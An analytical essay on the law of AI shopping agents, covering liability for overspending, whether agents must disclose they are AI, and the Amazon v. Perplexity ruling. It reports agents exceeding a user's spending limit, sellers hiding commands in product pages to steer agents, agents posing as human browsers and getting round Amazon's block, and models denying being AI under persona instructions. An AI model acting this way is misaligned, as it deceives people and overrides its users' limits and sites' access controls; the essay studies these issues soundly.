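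The text of section 10 is narrower, covering an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the shopper had ordered from the shop's own chatbot and typed 11 phones instead of 1, and the chatbot gave her no chance to correct the error, she could cancel the order. She could do so only if she told the shop promptly, followed its reasonable instructions for returning the phones, and hadn't used them. The shop couldn't remove this right in its terms.

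In the $900 case, the shopper typed the correct limit and the software got it wrong. The error wasn't hers, even though one could argue that the agent belongs to the company that runs it and that she was therefore dealing with "someone else's" agent. The drafters' comments leave errors by the software itself mainly to the general law of mistake, which would usually let her cancel only if the shop had reason to know that something was wrong or if enforcing the sale would be grossly unfair. An order for a $900 phone wouldn't look wrong to the shop. The buyer has a stronger case for canceling in Proskauer's example, where an agent misreads a request for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and orders 101 two-packs, because a shop might well wonder why a household wanted so much.

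Another part of section 10 could help her. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can cancel a transaction if the other would have caught the error by doing the same. A shop could lose the sale if it agreed to check every order against the buyer's limit, perhaps in a signed purchase instruction, and then failed to do so.

Stanford Law School and the Future of Privacy Forum both recommend a confirmation screen, which would prevent many of these disputes. But it can shift the loss to the shopper. If her agent shows her the $900 price and she approves it without reading, the company can argue that she accepted the purchase. If the agent clicks through the shop's confirmation page by itself, she has no chance to correct the mistake.

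**Disputing the card payment.** The U.S. Code caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card at $50. *Special credit card provisions* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines unauthorized use as use by a "person" other than the cardholder who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. The shopper let the agent use her card, which suggests apparent authority, and she now has an expensive phone. Software also isn't a person, so a court might treat the purchase as her own.

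She has a better chance if she disputes the goods instead. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says that credit-card customers can dispute a purchase that they haven't accepted or that didn't arrive as agreed. The shop sent the phone that the agent ordered, so she would have to argue that she hasn't accepted it. That will be easier if she leaves it in its box.

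The shopper would be in a weaker position with a debit card. Goodwin explains that once a consumer gives an agent her payment credentials, the law presumes that its payments are authorized, even if it does something she never intended. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, also warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank can't use a contract to increase its customers' liability for unauthorized debit payments. But that rule doesn't protect the shopper if the law counts the payment as authorized.

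Private rules may matter more in practice than any of this. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, also from a law firm, predicts that payment networks' technical standards and rules will determine how such disputes work long before courts or legislatures do. Shops are writing rules too. Target's terms treat an agent's purchases as authorized by the customer, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. A shop's terms can't change federal payment law, though many customers will probably assume they can.

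**Claiming from the agent company.** The shopper's most natural complaint is against the company whose agent ignored her limit. A human assistant who did this would owe her $400, but if she also kept the phone, she would get a $900 phone for $500. It would be fairer for her to return it and claim the $150 that this cost her.

Whether she gets even that depends largely on the company's terms of service. Proskauer found that the makers of early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what their products did, and some terms required users to cover claims against the maker. A court might refuse to enforce terms that are badly hidden or grossly unfair, but few people will go to court over $150. The company can therefore avoid paying for most of these losses even if a court wouldn't enforce its terms.

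In the EU and UK, she would have a much simpler remedy. Consumers there can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so she could return the phone and lose little more than the postage. This right usually doesn't cover hotel rooms or concert tickets for a fixed date, which are also hard to resell.

### Claims by people outside the contract

Contract and payment rules mostly help people who deal with one another. If the phone customer's agent cancels her brother's line by mistake, he may have no contract with any company behind the agent. He would need another basis for a claim, and there are four main ones.

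| Basis | Who pays | What the claimant must show | Difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The employer, or sometimes another principal | A worker committed a legal wrong while doing the job | Software isn't a worker and can't commit a legal wrong |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness by someone who owed a duty of care, and a resulting loss | Many courts restrict claims for purely financial losses |
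| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defective product caused a type of harm that the law covers | Overpaying for something usually isn't covered |
| Consumer law | The business dealing with the consumer | A misleading claim, an unfair term or the breach of a consumer right | It protects customers better than strangers |

Vicarious liability would suit the brother best, because he wouldn't have to show that the company itself was careless. If a human employee had carelessly cancelled his line, the employer would generally be liable, even if it had trained its staff well. Courts could extend this rule to AI agents by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. That seems right, because otherwise a company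 could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with software that makes the same mistakes.

A negligence claim can succeed without this extension, as it did in Moffatt, but the claimant has to identify what the company should have done differently. This is easy in the $900 case, because a few lines of ordinary code could block any payment above the customer's limit. It is much harder when an agent misjudges what a customer meant by a "better" phone. Moffatt was also helped by the fact that courts have long allowed claims for financial loss caused by careless statements, but the brother's loss came from an action, and he had never relied on anything the agent told him.

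The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, which matters for agents built on another company's AI model. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms.

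The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If an agent deleted the shopper's family photos, she could have a claim for the cost of recovering them. She couldn't claim for the expensive phone, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is the main risk with agents that shop. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

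Consumer law may fill part of this gap. If a company advertises that its agent "never goes over budget" and the agent overspends, the advertisement may be unlawful, whatever the terms of service say about errors. The Future of Privacy Forum says that an agent provider may also break competition or consumer law if it favours its own goods or makes sellers pay for a place in the agent's listings. These rules are most useful when a regulator enforces them, because a single customer loses too little to sue and may never find out why the agent chose a particular shop.

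Regulators have mostly applied existing law to agents, as the UK regulators did in their joint statement of October 2026. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for shops, reports in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that no law in force in the US, EU or UK is written specifically for purchases by AI agents. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued no guidance on such purchases by May 2026, according to the website State of AI. Applying existing law prevents companies from claiming that no law covers their agents. But American shoppers still don't know whether an agent's payment above their limit counts as authorized, and a regulator could settle that with brief guidance.

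### Who should bear the cost?

The usual economic argument is that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose an agent overspends once in every 1,000 purchases, and each mistake costs $150 to undo. A company that handles a million purchases a year would then cause $150,000 in losses. A $40,000 safeguard that prevented nine tenths of them would save $135,000, so the company should build it. But if users bear the losses, the company saves nothing directly by building it. No single user would pay $40,000 for the safeguard, and most would never learn that they needed it.

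Companies can also spread the cost across their users. The losses in this example average 15 cents per purchase, which the company could add to its fees. A user would rather pay 15 cents each time than face a small chance of losing $150. Credit cards work roughly this way, because the $50 limit on a cardholder's liability leaves most fraud losses with card issuers and shops, which can then invest in detecting fraud. Issuers don't much like this arrangement, and one of their trade groups, America's Credit Unions, titled its explanation of the rules *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*.

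There is a reasonable case for leaving some losses with users, who choose to delegate, benefit from the time saved, and know what they want better than any company does. If companies had to cover every disappointing purchase, some people would give careless instructions, and a few would lie about what they had asked for. Agency law offers a good test, which is that a user should bear the cost of a purchase if a reasonable assistant would have thought her instructions allowed it. If she asks for "a good phone" and gets a $900 one, that may be her fault, but not if she set a $500 limit. The company's logs should show which instruction she gave, and if the company hasn't kept them, a court should generally believe her.

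The argument for holding developers liable, rather than the companies that deploy agents, is that developers can correct a fault for everyone at once. But an agent often has several developers, and Kolt's two criteria can point to different ones. The company that trained the model usually has more money to compensate victims, but the company that built the shopping app could have prevented the mistake much more easily by adding a spending check. If courts always held the richest company liable, model developers would probably require small firms to cover their losses, or stop selling to them.

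There are good reasons to make the deployer pay first and then let it recover the money from a developer that was at fault. The deployer chose the agent, earns money from it and is usually the only company the customer knows. It is also much better placed than the customer to find out whether the model, the app or an outside tool failed. This works only if the deployer can recover the money. A small deployer may have signed a large developer's terms without a chance to negotiate, and those terms may rule out a claim. The law would need to limit such terms between businesses too.

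A shop that doesn't know about the limit can't prevent the mistake, although it profits from selling a more expensive phone. But a shop that has hidden commands in its product pages, as some sellers did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, should refund the full price and the cost of the return.

For minor mistakes, strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it wasn't careless, may be easier on small firms than a rule requiring specific safeguards. A start-up that handles 2,000 purchases a year would expect two overspends, costing $300 in total. It could pay that instead of spending $40,000 on a safeguard, and its customers would be no worse off. But a single large loss, such as an agent mistakenly ordering $200,000 of stock for a small business, could bankrupt the start-up and leave the customer without compensation. Compulsory insurance would protect the customer,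 but insurers will charge new firms more until they have enough data on how often agents fail. A firm can limit its losses more cheaply by capping what its agent may spend.

**Open-source makers.** Someone who publishes an agent's code for free has no customers to charge for insurance, and can't recall copies that other people have modified. Making that person pay for every misuse would discourage people from publishing code. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. This rule seems sensible, as long as a large company can't avoid liability by releasing its agent's code for free while earning money from the service around it.

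It does leave a gap for people who run free agents at home. If the shopper had installed one herself, she would be both deployer and user, and would probably have to pay the $150. A liability rule can't do much about this when there is no business to bear the cost. But she could give the agent a $500 prepaid card, which would stop the purchase even if the agent ignored her instructions.

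## What must an agent tell others about itself and its user?

The shop that sold the $900 phone had a strong claim to its money largely because it knew nothing about the buyer's limit. It may not have known that software placed the order. An agent can disclose or withhold three facts: that it is an AI, which product it is, and for whom it acts. Different people need different facts, and disclosing each has different drawbacks for the user, though people debating transparency often treat the three as one.

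### Who needs to know what

Suppose the phone customer's agent calls her old network to cancel and reaches an adviser whose job is to talk customers out of leaving. He needs to know from the start that the caller is an AI, and nothing less specific is enough, because he will otherwise choose his questions and tone to suit a human. The comparison site that sent the agent a list of tariffs an hour earlier didn't need to know this. Its owner might care how many pages the agent loads, but a cap on requests limits that for any visitor, human or AI.

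The product's name matters mostly after something has gone wrong, and the adviser can't do much with it during a call. If forty customers lose their numbers in a week, the network will want to know whether the same agent product requested all forty codes, so that it can block that product and warn the developer. A reference number that can be traced to the developer when someone reports a fault would serve almost as well, without showing whether the customer pays for an expensive agent or uses a free one.

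The old network can't end a contract without knowing whose it is, so an agent cancelling one must say whom it acts for. The network also needs proof of the customer's permission, since plenty of people know her name. Other tasks require less disclosure, such as a postcode to check coverage or proof of payment to buy a prepaid SIM card. Personal liability encourages human agents to name their principals, but it gives software no such incentive.

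### The case for telling people

An agent can deceive the adviser without stating anything false. If it has a warm human voice, sighs at the cancellation fee and mentions that money is tight, he may waive the fee out of sympathy for a caller he assumes is human. Even if the customer really is short of money, he didn't get to decide how to respond to a machine reporting her hardship, and he might have responded differently.

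The adviser also needs to judge how far to rely on what he hears. A customer who says she wants to give up her number presumably knows what she wants, whereas an agent that says this for her may have misunderstood her. If the adviser knew he was dealing with an AI, he could text the customer to confirm before doing anything she can't reverse.

Hidden agents also create problems for people who don't use them. Suppose that 20 of every 100 callers are agents (an invented figure) and none of them says so. If the network adds a two-minute check to every call, the 80 human callers lose 160 minutes in total. If the agents identified themselves, the network could check only those 20 calls. People are already often unsure whether they are dealing with an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 people in the UK, and 62.6% said they had been unsure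 whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

### What agents lose by identifying themselves

Users can earn less when their agent discloses that it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured this with 2,234 people in an online game. Groups of three had to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left the third with nothing. Each group played ten rounds, one of which counted for real money. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human, and nobody could see their own label. Any gap in earnings therefore came from how people treated the label.

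In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled "Human". Players labelled "Human" who faced one opponent with each label opened by offering 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled "AI" also took part in fewer final deals (83.5%, against 88.2% for players labelled "Human"), but Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap to the smaller shares that players labelled "AI" received in the deals they joined.

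The researchers also tested whether people treat an AI better when they know that a person's money is at stake. They told some groups that the AI acted independently and others that it acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.160 a round in the first case and £0.148 in the second. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The phone customer may therefore still face most of the penalty for using an agent, even if she says that she sent it.

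If the adviser could offer her a £50 credit, a loss of the same proportion would cost her £9. But an adviser usually works within limits set by his employer and doesn't keep what he refuses her. The players in the game are more like a stranger selling a second-hand bike, who keeps whatever the buyer fails to negotiate off the price. The game was also highly simplified, and all the players came from one online sample in the United States.

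Websites can also treat agents worse by turning them away. Browsers and bots name themselves to websites in a line of text called a User-Agent string. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited the 10,000 most popular sites under different names, changing nothing else about the browser. When they used ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches pages for its users, 21% of sites refused a page that they served to an ordinary Chrome browser. Another 5% sent a different page. Only 0.5% of sites refused a visitor named Firefox, and 5.7% refused an unknown research bot, so many sites were reacting specifically to the AI names.

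These figures need care because the researchers weren't OpenAI, so a site that refused them had turned away an impostor. In a smaller test, they used Anthropic's real page-fetching software, which connects from an address the company publishes. It received 77% of the pages that their imitation of it had been refused. Much of the penalty therefore falls on agents that give a name they can't prove, such as one the phone customer runs on her own laptop. Chen and colleagues also left out login and shopping-cart pages, so their results show little about how sites treat an agent that buys or cancels something.

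Websites currently serve fewer pages to an agent that declares itself without proof than to one that pretends to be Chrome. A disclosure duty that only honest developers obey would make this worse. Requiring disclosure would work better alongside limits on how sellers use the information, such as a ban on charging a customer more because she sent an agent.

### What identification reveals about the user

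Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, raises a different objection. Services have several reasons to want an agent's identity, including assigning liability, blocking attacks and protecting their advertising income. These purposes call for different information, and some don't require an identity at all. If an agent carries the same identifier everywhere, different services could also link the activities of the person behind it.

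Advertisers already track people across websites, but Flanagan argues that agents may reveal more, because a request to an agent contains a purpose and a set of limits as well as a destination. An airline that records a visit to its website learns that someone looked at flights, while her instructions to an agent might show that she has a medical condition, has a spending limit, and is travelling to a job interview her employer doesn't know about.

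The phone customer's agent might tell a comparison site that she can pay at most £15 a month and needs a handset that works with her hearing aids. If the agent uses the same identifier on a site for cheap flats and with a debt adviser, a data broker could work out that a woman with hearing loss is in financial trouble and about to move, though none of those services needed to know all of that. Her current network could also learn that she was comparing offers before she had decided to leave.

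Flanagan gives no evidence that anyone has done this with agents yet. The argument is persuasive for identifiers that belong to one user and stay the same across services, but it barely applies to a statement that the caller is an AI, because millions of agents could make the same statement. Flanagan also points out that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and technical methods for doing so exist.

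Disabled users have more to lose than others when agents must identify themselves. Someone who relies on an agent because she finds websites hard to navigate reveals little by saying that she uses one, as long as many other people use agents for convenience. But if a company sells its agent specifically to blind people, giving the product's name reveals her blindness to every shop she visits. It would be reasonable to let her agent say that it is an AI but withhold its product name. If a site refuses all declared agents, a sighted customer can still open the page herself, but a blind customer may have no other way to use it.

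For the phone contract, a fair division might look like this.

| Step | That it is an AI | Which product it is | For whom it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads tariffs on a comparison site | Not needed to prevent deception, though the site may want to know | Not needed | No |
| Asks the new network's adviser about coverage | Yes, at the start | Not needed | No, a postcode is enough |
| Signs the new contract | Yes, if a person handles the order | A traceable reference | Yes |
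| Requests the code that moves her number | Yes, if a person handles the request | A traceable reference | Yes, with proof that she allowed it |
| Asks the old network to waive the fee | Yes, at the start | A traceable reference | Yes, but not her budget or her reasons |

The request to waive the fee is the hardest case, because the adviser may be less generous once he knows he is talking to an AI. But if the waiver is a favour, the user has no right to get it by misleading him about who is asking. If the network owes her the waiver, his attitude to AI shouldn't affect it, and she needs a way to enforce her right. Neither case gives her agent a good reason to pose as a person.

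### What products on the market disclose

Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 products has the best-known figures on what agents disclose. It found that 21 had no documented default for telling users or third parties that they are AI. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and their IP address ranges, so that websites could verify them. Six explicitly used User-Agent strings like Chrome's and residential or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors.

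Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents up to 31 December 2025 and did not test how the agents behaved, although they opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could. They wrote "None found" where they found no information and "None" where they confirmed that a feature was missing. The count of 21 products reflects missing documentation, so some may do more than their makers have written down, as with the stop buttons. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied and only four of the thirty entries drew substantive comments. The lack of corrections from the other developers is therefore weak evidence that their entries are accurate.

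The figure shows that a shop or regulator couldn't learn from the public documents what most of these products tell people. It doesn't establish the index's broader claim that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature" by default. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* repeated that claim in February 2026 and put the more careful version in a footnote.

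The finding that six products look like human visitors is stronger, because it rests on their developers' public statements. Browser Use's developer, for example, advertises that the agent browses "like a human". The seven products with published identifiers deserve less credit than they seem to, since publishing a name doesn't guarantee using it. Perplexity publishes names for its bots, but Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported that Perplexity also used undeclared ones. Amazon has separately sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, after objecting that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

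Business platforms generally leave it to the companies that deploy their agents to tell people they are dealing with an AI. If the bill-saving service builds its agent on such a platform and forgets to add a notice, the adviser may never learn that he is talking to an AI, and the platform can argue that its terms made the service responsible for telling him.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count by testing what each product tells people. A later study, *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), examined the web traffic of six agents and found that they increasingly resembled human visitors but still left traces. A real browser attaches notes to each request, such as whether the user started it. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, these notes broke the rules that real browsers follow. Staufer said in Cambridge's announcement that website operators "can no longer distinguish" people from agents and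 scrapers. That now looks too strong for a large site whose engineers can search for such traces, but it is probably still true of a small shop. Someone who receives an agent's email has no web traffic to inspect.

### Do models admit to being AI?

The adviser could ask whether they are dealing with an AI. *RealityTest* gave 784 people from 49 countries imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other speaker was an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the replies. Other replies included questions about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") and requests for something an AI might fail at, such as a video call. People were especially unlikely to ask directly in dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real person.

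The researchers then put the direct questions to AI models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion. The models' instructions did not mention disclosure. The share of answers that disclosed that the model was an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across six speech models.

| Text model | Answers that admitted to being an AI |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
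| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |

Google's models were among the least likely to disclose that they were AI, in both text and speech. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a developer that tests its agent with a single phrase such as "Are you a bot?" could get a very misleading result. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

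A deployer can also undo whatever disclosure the developer achieved. A single instruction to suppress disclosure brought the disclosure rates of even the best models in *RealityTest* below 30%. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions, twenty times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. Instructions can reduce disclosure even when they aren't dishonest. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) gave models professional roles, such as financial adviser or neurosurgeon, and asked about their expertise. The models disclosed that they were AI in 36.2% of answers, compared with more than 99% without a role.

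*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that developers train models to admit to being AI whenever someone asks directly, with some allowance for role-play. This would help in every product built on the model, including those whose deployers never thought about disclosure. But people would still have to suspect they were dealing with an AI and ask plainly, which most people in the *RealityTest* study didn't do. For an agent that sends emails or makes calls, developers can more reliably disclose that it is an AI by using ordinary software around the model to label every email or play a recorded sentence at the start of every call, regardless of what the model would have said.

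### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A grace period that ended on 2 December 2026 covered only the marking of AI-generated content.

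The law covers an agent that deals with a stranger for a private user. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain that people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, but that the provider keeps its own. So the phone customer needn't do anything, but the company that sells her the agent must have built it to identify itself to the adviser, even though he is at work and speaks for a company. The law also covers free and open-source agents. It may not cover an agent that someone assembles at home from free components, because the makers of components that aren't AI systems in themselves have no such duty.

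If an agent only exchanges data with other computers, Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require it to identify itself. Developers often can't tell in advance whether their agent will interact with a person. In that case, the guidelines expect the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier draft, called this "a meaningful expansion" and noted that the Act never uses the word "agent".

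The European Commission also specifies how an agent must disclose that it is an AI. A label at the top of an email or a spoken statement at the start of a call is enough, but a line in the terms and conditions, a hidden digital mark or the word "assistant" alone is not. The agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks, so a developer whose model discloses that it is an AI in only 13% of its answers can't rely on the model to do this. The exception for obvious cases applies only where an average person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. A coding tool sold only to professional programmers may qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't.

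The guidelines go further still and say that agents must disclose whom they act for, though Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. Read literally, the guidelines would make the agent name the phone customer even when it only asks about coverage in her kitchen, which is the kind of needless exposure that worries Flanagan. This would also be in tension with EU data protection law, which says companies should process no more personal data than they need. A more sensible reading would let the agent say that it acts for a customer and give her name only when the task requires it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

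National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible mainly where one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. A national authority would normally oversee a bill-saving app that runs on another company's model.

US state laws are narrower. As enacted, California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure protects the user from liability. *RealityTest* cites the Act, alongside the EU's law, as a requirement for AI systems to disclose what they are, which overstates its scope. The Act applies to any person, so it could cover a private user whose agent poses as human while lying about the condition of a second-hand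 phone. It wouldn't cover a phone call to cancel a contract.

Utah's law, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, generally requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the consumer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some licensed professions. Maine's 2025 law bans using a chatbot in trade in a way that might mislead a consumer into thinking it is human. Both laws protect consumers who deal with businesses. When the phone customer's agent rings her old network, she is the consumer and the adviser is not, so neither law entitles him to an honest answer if he asks whether the caller is human. His employer would have to rely on the general law of fraud and show that it lost something by believing the caller was human.

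## May a website refuse an agent that its customer has sent?

A shop that knows it is dealing with an agent may not want to serve it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, is about whether Amazon can turn away Comet's agent when an Amazon customer has sent it.

*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) is the most important ruling so far. Judge Milan Smith wrote it on 4 August 2026 for a three-judge panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states.

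### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer and works much like Google Chrome, with an optional agent called the Assistant. A user might ask the Assistant to buy a kettle on Amazon.

1. The browser on her computer requests a page, and Amazon's servers send it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
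3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The browser makes the click, which sends Amazon a new request, and the cycle repeats.

Perplexity's servers receive pictures of Amazon's pages and direct the clicks, but they never exchange data with Amazon's servers. The court took its clearest account of this from a brief supporting Perplexity, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and three other organisations.

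Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents could not use the store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a User-Agent string showing that the user had switched on an agent. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still served the same customer when she browsed for herself. In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing Comet by identifying it as Chrome.

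PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it then put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string, and the appeals court didn't settle the point.

Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and to stay out if told to. A company that expected Amazon to exclude its agent would understandably be reluctant to identify it.

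### From the complaint to the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law. In the complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon described a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had indicated that the decision was close, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, she barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's protected systems and told it to destroy the data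 it had obtained there. She delayed the order for seven days, and the appeals court then suspended the order until it had heard the appeal, so the ban had little or no practical effect.

At the June hearing, one appeals judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The panel overturned the ban in August. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

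The lawsuit continues in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on a technical account of where the data went, so Amazon could reopen the question if that account proved wrong.

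### Why the user, and not Perplexity, accessed Amazon

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer protected by the law, did so without authorization or beyond what it was allowed, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. The loss requirement was no obstacle in the lower court, because Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to keep Comet out. Amazon's case failed on the requirement that Perplexity itself intentionally accessed a computer.

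The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The court held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". But a company can break into a computer with a tool, so the court asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to get into Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system, and here only the user's browser had entered Amazon's. Perplexity had received screenshots and returned instructions, which was not enough to count as access.

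Amazon argued that the clicks were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. The comparison slightly favors Perplexity, because Safari doesn't choose which product to buy.

The court admitted that earlier cases didn't fit well either. In 2016 it had held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook had told the company to stop. But in that case the court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, and mostly discussed whether that access was authorized. In 2022 a lower court declined to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that recorded pages Facebook had already sent to its users, but Comet's agent does more than record pages.

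Another reason for the court to read the Act narrowly was that it is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, a customer who sent Comet to buy a kettle might have helped to commit a federal crime.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It said the Assistant might not find customers the best price or delivery option, but the court considered this harm too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The court concluded that a ban would "impair consumer choice".

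### What the ruling leaves open

The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents. It interpreted two computer-access statutes on the facts of the case, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence). In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". That is too broad a reading of a preliminary ruling about one product.

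The result could also depend on where the agent runs. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides, so a machine under OpenAI's control contacts the shop. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a provider with more control over its agent would count as entering the shop's servers. Two agents could therefore buy the same kettle on the same instructions and have different legal status, because of a difference that most of their users would never know about.

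If the user is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be responsible for that access, a point that law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The court thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalize using Comet in this way. A more realistic risk for users is that Amazon closes their accounts for breaking its terms. Nothing in the court record suggests that Amazon has done so, perhaps because these users are also its paying customers.

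### Should courts presume that the agent has permission?

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that courts should ask whom the agent was acting for, not where its software runs. If the agent was following its user's instructions, a court would presume that the agent's provider had the same right to access the site as the user. The site could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own ends.

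Wu argues partly from agency law, under which someone with an account can act through a helper, although the helper's authority extends only to the task. Wu also relies on *Van Buren v. United States*, in which a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for that purpose. Wu compares Amazon's objection to the department's rule, since Amazon lets the customer in and objects only to how she shops. Finally, Wu argues that people need to know in advance what counts as a crime, and a customer can't know that if the answer depends on which machine her agent runs on.

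The argument from *Van Buren* is the weakest of these. The sergeant in that case had his own permission, whereas Perplexity was relying on a customer's after Amazon had expressly refused Perplexity access. Power Ventures lost on similar facts, and the 2026 panel distinguished that case without overruling it.

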